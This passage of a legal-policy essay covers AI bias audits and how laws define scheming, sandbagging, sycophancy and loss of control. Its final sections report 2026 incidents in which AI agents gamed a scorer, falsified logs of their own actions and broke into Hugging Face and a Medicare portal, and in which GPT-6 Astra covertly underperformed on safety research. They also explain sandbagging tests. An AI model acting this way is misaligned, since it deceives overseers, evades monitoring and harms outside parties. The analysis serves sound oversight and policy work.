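The law requires the audit to test for disparate impact, and the city's rules specify the calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group, which gave 0.59 in the example. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability.

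Local Law 144 sets no passing score. The employer could publish its 0.59 figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant might use the figure as evidence under another law. The auditor does not have to compare error rates, which would be difficult anyway because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least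 17 possible cases at the same companies.

### Colorado's return to existing discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 AI law defined its own term, "algorithmic discrimination", instead of using "bias". The term covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact that resulted from an AI system and disadvantaged people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from it.

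In May 2026 the state replaced that law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says the new law replaces the concept of algorithmic discrimination with a system of notices and disclosures. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that it also removed the duty of care and the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments.

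Neither "algorithmic discrimination" nor "bias" appears in the new text. If an automated tool materially influences an adverse decision about someone's job, home, loan or other listed matter, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human review. The right to correction does not cover predictions or scores, so a rejected applicant could correct a wrong employment date but not the score.

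Colorado removed the defined term and the preventive duties that went with it, but discrimination remains unlawful under the state's existing statutes. The new law confirms that applicants can sue both the deployer and the developer, and divides fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Complying with the notice rules is no defence.

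### Bias as political slant

In July 2025 President Donald Trump used "bias" in a political sense in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its "Unbiased AI Principles" require large language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

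The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology and criticizes models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". NIST's SP 1270 advises developers to look for human and systemic bias. Instructing a model to describe half of all engineers as women might reduce bias in NIST's sense but introduce it in the order's sense.

The conflict is limited in practice. SP 1270 is not binding, and the order does not cover the hiring tool, which sorts applications and is not a language model. The order requires agencies to put its principles into their contracts. A supplier that breaks such a contract can lose it and may have to pay for removing the model.

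Political slant is also harder to measure than a gap in selection rates. One method is to compare a model's answers to mirrored requests, such as requests to argue for and against a tax cut. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 questions and looked for signs such as personal political opinions and one-sided coverage. These tests can reveal unequal treatment, but people still have to decide when equal treatment is right, because a model that gives both sides equal weight may be neutral but untruthful if the evidence strongly favours one side.

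### Do bias tests show that a company obeys the law?

Companies have good reasons to want favourable test results to count in their defence. Courts already use statistics in discrimination cases, and a single rejected applicant cannot see a pattern that appears only across thousands of decisions. Engineers also need to know in advance what to measure. Some companies would probably test less if careful testing brought no legal benefit, because an unfavourable result could help the people suing them.

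In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued against relying automatically on tests. Under EU law, judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage matters and whether the employer can justify it, so there is no fixed threshold that an engineer could write into a program. In another paper that year, they argued that tests based on equal error rates preserve whatever inequality is already in the data. The managers' ratings in the hiring example show how this can happen.

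In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion had passed a written exam at about 68% of the rate for white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The US Supreme Court held that the promotion results were not a defence to a discrimination claim about the exam.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The pass rates fell well below the four-fifths mark. The Court still ruled against New Haven, because a statistical gap alone was not strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact case.

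An employer using the hiring tool therefore could not treat a ratio above 0.8 as a complete defence, or a ratio of 0.59 as sufficient reason to change the results by race. If A and B were racial groups, a lower passing score for group B would also break a 1991 federal ban on using different cut-off scores by race. It would be safer to look for a better way to judge everyone's qualifications, which might also reveal the errors in the managers' ratings.

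### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a company that sells AI screening software to employers. The applicants allege that the software is more likely to reject people who are Black, disabled or over 40. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

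Workday then argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. It relied on decisions by two appeals courts elsewhere in the country, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed, and on 6 July 2026 Workday lost its request for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates or whether a bias test could show that it does not.

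In the ruling closest to that dispute, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests served to provide legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator.

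The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed. But she ordered Workday to produce its official reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools itself, so the reports could show what it knew about possible disparities.

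The ruling gives companies a reason to have lawyers direct their tests, as Maatman and colleagues, writing for the law firm Duane Morris, recommend. Applicants may then learn that a company tested its software, but not what the results were. New York's published ratios give them more information, though only about the groups that the city's audit covers. If Workday later used favourable results in its defence, it would probably have to disclose the underlying data, since courts do not usually let a party rely on some privileged material while keeping the rest secret.

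Even a full set of results might not answer every claim. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let one plaintiff argue that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Comparing selection rates by race and sex would not detect such inferences. To detect them, the software company would need to know which applicants had been ill, and many would not want to say.

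### The Justice Department's attack on the guidelines

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, at first supported Mobley's efforts to keep his case going. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate-impact theory.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race because unequal outcomes could make them liable regardless of intent. This is a serious objection to using the four-fifths rule as a target, since the quickest way to reach a ratio of 0.8 in the hiring example was to accept unqualified people from one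 group.

The opinion would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. It treats employment practices as "presumptively job related" (quoted in the legal blog Religion Clause, 2026) and leaves liability only for irrational or arbitrary ones. An employer could easily defend the hiring tool on that basis, because selecting people whom managers had rated highly is plausibly related to the job. Under the traditional approach, the employer would have to prove the connection, and the court could examine whether the ratings were sound.

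Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies reply that the Supreme Court has long found that both parts of Title VII can work together. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they also criticise the opinion for relying on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and for ignoring the majority's solution. Their objection to the presumption seems particularly strong, because Title VII itself requires employers to prove that a practice is job-related.

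The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind courts or repeal a statute. According to Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that liability for disparate impact would continue without them. Applicants could still sue under Title VII, and the plaintiffs in *Mobley* also have claims under California law. Auditors in New York City would still have to calculate the same ratio under the city's own rules.

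## How are newer names such as "scheming" and "loss of control" being written into law?

Legislators began to define "scheming" and "loss of control" while researchers were still arguing about these terms. Judges therefore have nothing comparable to the decades of discrimination cases they could draw on in the first lawsuits over biased hiring software. Most of the new definitions are in bills that may never become law. But California already uses "loss of control" in a statute, and the companies that signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter have accepted its definition of deception.

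### Where the words come from

"Scheming" and "sycophancy" entered AI safety partly through a 2021 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She compared the developer of a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include "saints", who want to help; "sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child; and "schemers", who behave well at the interview so that they can take over the company. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that several leading models could scheme in its experiments. It described scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives".

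A sandbagger in golf or poker hides how good they are to win later. AI researchers use "sandbagging" for a model that strategically does worse on a test than it could, for example because a high score might lead its developer to restrict it.

Sycophancy usually involves no such strategy. In its analysis of the bill *AB 2023* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes sycophancy as output biased towards reinforcing a user's beliefs and preferences. The committee traces it to the stage of training in which developers use human feedback to make a model helpful.

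"AI psychosis" describes something that happens to the user, not the system. *'AI psychosis' bills pass Senate, House committees* (Brestovansky, 2026) describes it as a trend in which habitual chatbot users develop delusional beliefs that the chatbot's answers make worse. It is a journalist's term, not a medical diagnosis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the two Aarhus researchers who objected to "hallucination", suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

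### The definitions in S. 2938

On 29 September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, a bill that defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". The bill's two examples are a system hiding "its true capabilities and objectives" and a system attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The first example repeats Apollo's description almost word for word, so the drafters probably took it from Apollo or from someone quoting Apollo.

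The definition covers deceiving designers and operators, but not users or the public. If a shop told its chatbot to lie to customers, the chatbot's lies would not be scheming. Deceiving a developer about a capability alone should count, because the definition gives "capabilities and objectives" as examples after the word "including". The "and" still leaves a small doubt about sandbagging, since a model could hide a capability without hiding any objective.

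The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven branches. Suppose a law firm instructs its chatbot to cite only real cases, and the chatbot invents one.

| What the AI system does | Does the invented case fit? |
|---|---|
| Behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming" | Yes |
| Deviates from its designers' or operators' rules | Yes |
| Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No |
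| Operates beyond the scope they intended | Arguably |
| Pursues goals other than those they intended | Probably not |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | No |
| "Otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | No |

A case needs to meet only one branch of the bill's definition to count as a loss-of-control scenario. The hypothetical case therefore qualifies, even though the firm can correct the chatbot or switch it off at any time. A chatbot that gives a 120-word answer when its operator has set a limit of 100 words also qualifies.

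A court could read the definition more narrowly. Only the last branch mentions harm, but the word "otherwise" may imply that the other six also concern harmful behaviour. The Supreme Court has also let the ordinary meaning of a defined term limit a broad definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritant chemicals on the door handles of her husband's lover. The chemicals met the statute's literal definition of a "chemical weapon", but the Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct, partly because people would not normally describe it as using a chemical weapon. Similarly, people would not normally call an invented citation a loss of control. The comparison is imperfect, because *Bond* also depended on the division of power between the federal government and the states.

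The breadth of the definition would matter most for the statistics. Loss-of-control scenarios and scheming behaviour both count as "adverse AI incidents", and the Department of Energy would have to test how likely each advanced system is to produce them. Suppose a model disobeys an instruction in one answer out of 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one incident in 10,000 answers is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Almost every model would get a similar result, whether it had miscounted words or disabled its monitoring. The department could avoid this by reporting results for each part of the definition separately.

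The bill would fine developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations at least $1 million a day if they refuse to take part in the testing program or withhold material that the department requests. Anyone who releases such a system without meeting those duties would face the same minimum fine. The bill would not fine a company because its model schemed.

In its comment *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the bill for targeting the failures most likely to cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The bill's definition of scheming is much closer to that aim than the first part of its definition of loss of control.

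The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Their letter referred to "rogue AI agent swarms", another informal name, which the bill does not define. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on this or the Senate's other AI bills. If Congress does not pass S. 2938 before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

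### Control and deception in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's text of the Code of Practice defines loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The law firm has lost none of these abilities. One false citation also falls far short of the systemic risks that the Code is meant to address, even if one could argue that nobody can "reliably" direct a model that sometimes ignores an instruction.

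The same entry lists possible origins of the risk, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. S. 2938 counts some of these behaviours as a loss of control, while the Code treats them as possible causes of a later loss of control.

The Code's glossary entry for "deception" covers behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This part does not require the model to have any aim, so some hallucinations could count as deception, such as a chatbot giving every tenant in a city the same wrong deadline. A single invented case would not count, because it is not systematic.

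The entry also includes behaviours that serve a goal by evading oversight, such as detecting a test and under-performing on it, which researchers would recognise as sandbagging. Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is the minimum that a term covers, so a signatory cannot argue that this behaviour falls outside the definition. The Code uses the word "sandbagging" in an appendix, where signatories promise to use testing methods that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. The Code does not define the word, but it gives sandbagging as an example of a defined term, so the meaning is fairly clear. "Scheming" appears in neither the glossary nor the lists of risks.

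Another entry is "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The entry covers access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Because "unauthorised" applies only to the other actor, the entry, read literally, would include an AI agent that moved its own weights to a backup server on an engineer's orders. The Code's rule that signatories interpret terms by their purpose should prevent this result.

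The Code also applies the term "insider threats", which security departments normally use for people, to AI models. It defines these threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and its examples include disgruntled employees and model self-exfiltration. A developer that plans its security around this definition has to consider what its own model could do with the access that engineers give it. Although "hostile" suggests intent, the entry also covers accidental leaks of a model.

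The Code's list of propensities puts "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks but doesn't define them. "Goal-pursuing" is especially broad, since a company that buys an AI agent wants it to pursue the goals it is given. "Lawlessness", which the Code defines and prints without quotation marks, would be easier to apply. Lawyers know its test of "reasonable regard" from negligence cases, and the test compares conduct with a standard, so nobody has to establish intent.

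### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on the day S. 2938 reached the Senate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The legislature's findings, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), list "loss of control" alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

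The definition of what developers must report is narrower. Loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The statute does not define "loss of control".

A separate clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count during an evaluation intended to bring it out. Without this exception, developers might test less for deception, because every case they found would become an official incident. But the exception also excludes the setting in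 which researchers are most likely to find deception.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's closed test environment and spends an hour on the internet before engineers stop it. Nobody is hurt. Several parts of S. 2938 would cover this, but California's loss-of-control clause would not. California's deception clause would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed the risk the clause requires.

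New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares both state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. The state definitions require actual harm for some incidents and include deceptive techniques, but the federal draft did neither. An earlier version of the New York law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, described the problem without naming it and might have covered the escaped agent. It applied when a model autonomously did something no user had requested and this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

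A month after the federal draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan brought deception back in their July 2026 bill. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer as a critical safety incident, with California's two conditions. Their summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), shortens this to a model "deceiving its developer". That wording could suggest that the deception has to succeed, but a model can use deceptive techniques and get caught.

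The bill covers loss of control in six words, "Loss of control of such model", without requiring an injury or defining the term. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, though its author is not a lawyer. That reading seems natural for the escaped agent. The phrase could also describe a developer losing a model to hackers, but the bill lists unauthorised access to model weights separately, which suggests that loss of control refers to the model's own behaviour.

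The undefined phrase "loss of control" handles the invented citation better than the seven-part definition in S. 2938 does, because in ordinary English the law firm has not lost control of anything. But it is less helpful in borderline cases. If an agent ignores one order to stop and obeys the next, a developer and the government could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had lost control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that differences over key definitions have often held up legislation.

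The July bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since issued a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

### The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

Two further federal proposals appeared in late 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described companies whose models "break out of test environments" but gave the failure no special name. A discussion draft of the bill followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

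*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. "Unintended" presumably means unintended by the developer. If so, a victim would only have to prove that the model did something its developer had not meant it to do, not that it schemed. The draft would also let a federal AI centre require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator can check that oversight before anyone loses control, whereas liability applies only after a model has acted.

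MONITOR would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. This would let regulators act before an incident, but they would need a way to measure the danger in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the metrics and definitions for loss of control did not yet exist. The warning was about the June draft, but the problem would be at least as serious for a regulator approving each model.

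### Sycophancy and "AI psychosis" in chatbot bills

California's 2025 statute on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires protocols for conversations about suicide and reminders to children that they are talking to a machine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not mention sycophancy in its list of the statute's duties. The 13 April 2026 version of AB 2023, a bill to extend children's protection, would require operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children. It defines "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Such a response is excessive if it is likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

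The second definition appears to borrow its test from California's privacy law, which already defines a "dark pattern", or manipulative interface, as one with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making or choice. The committee also quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs dark patterns. The drafters seem to have taken an informal name from AI research and attached that legal test to it.

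The bill's definition is narrower than the research meaning in two ways. First, researchers count agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the bill mentions only preferences and desires. The definition might therefore not cover a chatbot that agrees with a teenager that his classmates are sending him coded messages, which is the kind of exchange people call "AI psychosis". Other parts of the bill might help, since they would require operators to assess and reduce the risk of severe psychological harm to children. Second, the validation must have the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. If a model flatters people only because of how its developer trained it, prosecutors would have to show that effect rather than the purpose.

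Hawaii's legislators took up "AI psychosis" in two bills, SB 3001 and HB 2502, which passed committees in February 2026. The provisions that Brestovansky describes do not depend on the name, so a court could apply them without deciding whether anyone was psychotic. SB 3001 would require chatbot operators to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human, remind them at least hourly to take a break, and prepare protocols for users who mention self-harm. For children, operators would also have to prevent sexual content, simulated romance and claims that the chatbot is sentient.

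Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General warned that a ban on certain chatbot statements might count as regulating speech by its content, and that opponents could then challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts usually uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Protecting children can be such an interest, so the dispute would probably be about whether the restriction is narrow enough.

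Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a Florida judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment shielded the company behind Character AI, but that was an early ruling in one case.

The objection is weaker against requiring break reminders than against banning statements. It would be stronger against a law that prohibited chatbots from "causing AI psychosis" by agreeing with strange beliefs, because the state would have to decide which beliefs a chatbot may endorse. California's test is more likely to survive the objection because it focuses on manipulation, but whether an answer is "excessively sycophantic" still depends on the answer's content.

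### Intent, injury and how to test for them

The definitions differ in what somebody would have to prove, and therefore in what an evaluator could measure.

| Definition | Must there be an intention? | Must someone be injured? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, scheming | Apparently, because the behaviour is "to deceive" | No | Give the model a reason to hide an ability and compare scores |
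| S. 2938, first branch of loss of control | No | No | Count disobeyed instructions |
| Code, deception (false beliefs) | No | No | Check what users believe afterwards |
| Code, loss of control | No | No | Try to redirect, change and stop the model |
| SB 53, loss of control | No | Yes, death or bodily injury | None in advance; investigate afterwards |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER, deceptive techniques | Apparently, because they are used "to subvert" controls | No, but catastrophic risk must have increased | Monitor the model in ordinary use |
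| FRONTIER, loss of control | No | No | As for the Code, once regulators agree on a meaning |
| AB 2023, excessive sycophancy | Purpose or effect is enough | No | Compare answers with those of people |

Counting disobeyed instructions is easy but is a poor measure of danger. Testing the Code's version is more useful. An evaluator could give a model long tasks and order it to stop at 1,000 random moments. If it stopped every time, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that it failed less than 0.3% of the time, since 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. The Code does not specify whether 0.3% is low enough to be "reliable". The model might also behave differently outside the test, so the Code requires evaluations whose results hold in the real world.

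Scheming is harder to test because the evaluator has to infer a purpose. Apollo inferred one in its sandbagging test, which gave models arithmetic problems. In some runs, the models could read documents indicating that a high score would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Some models did much worse in those runs. Only the consequences of a high score had changed, so inability cannot explain the difference. Courts also infer people's intentions from this kind of evidence.

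A defence lawyer could still argue that the model may have taken the documents as a hint that its developer wanted a low score, and was trying to comply rather than deceive. An evaluator could check this by repeating the test with an explicit instruction to do as well as possible. If the scores stayed low, the innocent explanation would be much less convincing.

A model that recognises a test may also behave well until the test ends. The Code's evaluation appendix suggests fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. If a few examples raise a score from 40% to 85%, the model probably already had the ability, because so little training would rarely teach that much. Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability, but it doesn't show why the model hid it.

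Some definitions also involve intention indirectly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk can involve unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if such conduct is committed by an individual". California's law has a similar clause. Murder normally requires a particular state of mind. To apply the clause to a model, a court could imagine a person doing the same thing with an ordinary person's knowledge, or it could ignore the state-of-mind requirement. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not specify which.

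Evaluators can measure sycophancy by comparing AI answers with people's. A Stanford study that the California committee cites found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often on average than answers from people online. A regulator could repeat the comparison with children's questions, though it would still have to decide how much extra agreement is "excessive". Where AB 2023 refers to purpose, it would normally mean the company's purpose. If a company had tested two versions of a chatbot and released the more flattering one because children used it for longer, prosecutors could prove this from its records without having to establish whether the model itself had a purpose.

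## Do the legal categories fit the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers and an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. The European Union and California wrote their rules on reporting AI incidents before anything like this had happened, so the three cases are a good test of the categories in those rules.

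### What companies have to report

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as reproduced in AGORA, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to grave harm to people, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, or to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. In draft guidance for high-risk systems, published in September 2025, the European Commission interprets "indirectly" broadly. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the harm counts even though a person made the final decision.

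Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, and Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines. A signatory to the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly may report an incident well after it happens and still meet the deadline.

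The five-day deadline is puzzling because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four results in Article 3(49). On a strict reading, the Code requires a report only if the breach also led to one of those results. The drafters may instead have assumed that any serious breach would lead to one.

The Code also defines a "near miss", roughly a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A signatory may have to reassess its safety framework after a near miss, but Measure 9.3 sets no deadline for reporting one.

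California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, like loss of control, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but such a risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage.

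ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* is nearly right that the law requires reports only in cases of physical harm, but it omits the clause on models that deceive their developers, which does not require an injury.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

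*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many worked together on ways to get a passing score for tasks they could not do. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently more to learn how the automated scoring worked than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

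The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2021 essay helped bring "scheming" into AI safety, work for the evaluation group METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. Their evidence on the agents' behaviour is unusually direct because it includes about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. However, they had to use AI tools to read much of this material, and they described those tools as often unreliable. They also did not investigate earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's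 own systems.

### The Medicare portal and GPT-6 Astra

Much less is publicly known about the Australian case. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

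The third case involved underperformance rather than a break-in. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some safety research. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to make models more capable. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that the model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

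The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepted that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

### Which cases did the definitions cover?

The table compares the three cases with the two reporting rules and with the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury. Each cell gives the words that seem to decide whether the text covers the case.

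| Case | AI Act and Code | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unclear: "serious harm to property" and "placed on the market" | Not reportable, according to the state; "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves some doubt | Reportable: "loss of control" |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable: obligations "under Union law" | Probably not reportable: "death or bodily injury" | Probably reportable: "loss of control" |
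| GPT-6 Astra | Not reportable: none of the four results | Unclear: "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Unclear, for the same reason |

The attack on Hugging Face did not kill anyone, and a disruption of a few days is hardly "irreversible". Whether it seriously harmed property depends on what the agents damaged and whether a court would count data and repair costs as property. If the agents reached Europeans' personal data, the company might also have infringed obligations that protect a fundamental right, since the EU's Charter includes data protection. The Australian portal incident fits the definition less well, because the definition refers to obligations under EU law and most of the people affected would have been in Australia.

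The Hugging Face attack involved conduct that SB 53 covers, but on too small a scale. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists three kinds of conduct that a catastrophic risk can involve, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but nothing suggests that the attack came near 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

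The clause on deception gives the best argument for the opposite answer. Agents falsified records that OpenAI might have used to monitor them. The clause makes an exception only for evaluations meant to bring out deception of the developer. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym was designed to make agents attack a test program, not tamper with OpenAI's records, so the exception may not apply.

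That alone would not make the incident reportable. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not obviously one of the developer's "controls". The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A few small falsifications might not show that, but hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on an outside company might.

GPT-6 Astra raises a similar question about whether secretly doing poor work counts as subverting a control. The two are different, but safety research includes building and testing controls. If a model secretly does a poor job of testing a monitor, the developer may trust a monitor that does not work. S. 2938's definition of "scheming behavior" would probably cover this more easily, because it includes deceiving designers or operators by hiding capabilities.

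### The effect of requiring death or injury

An injury requirement has some advantages. A company can more easily tell whether somebody was hurt than decide whether it has lost control of a model. The requirement also keeps trivial errors out of the reports, unlike the first branch of S. 2938's definition of loss of control.

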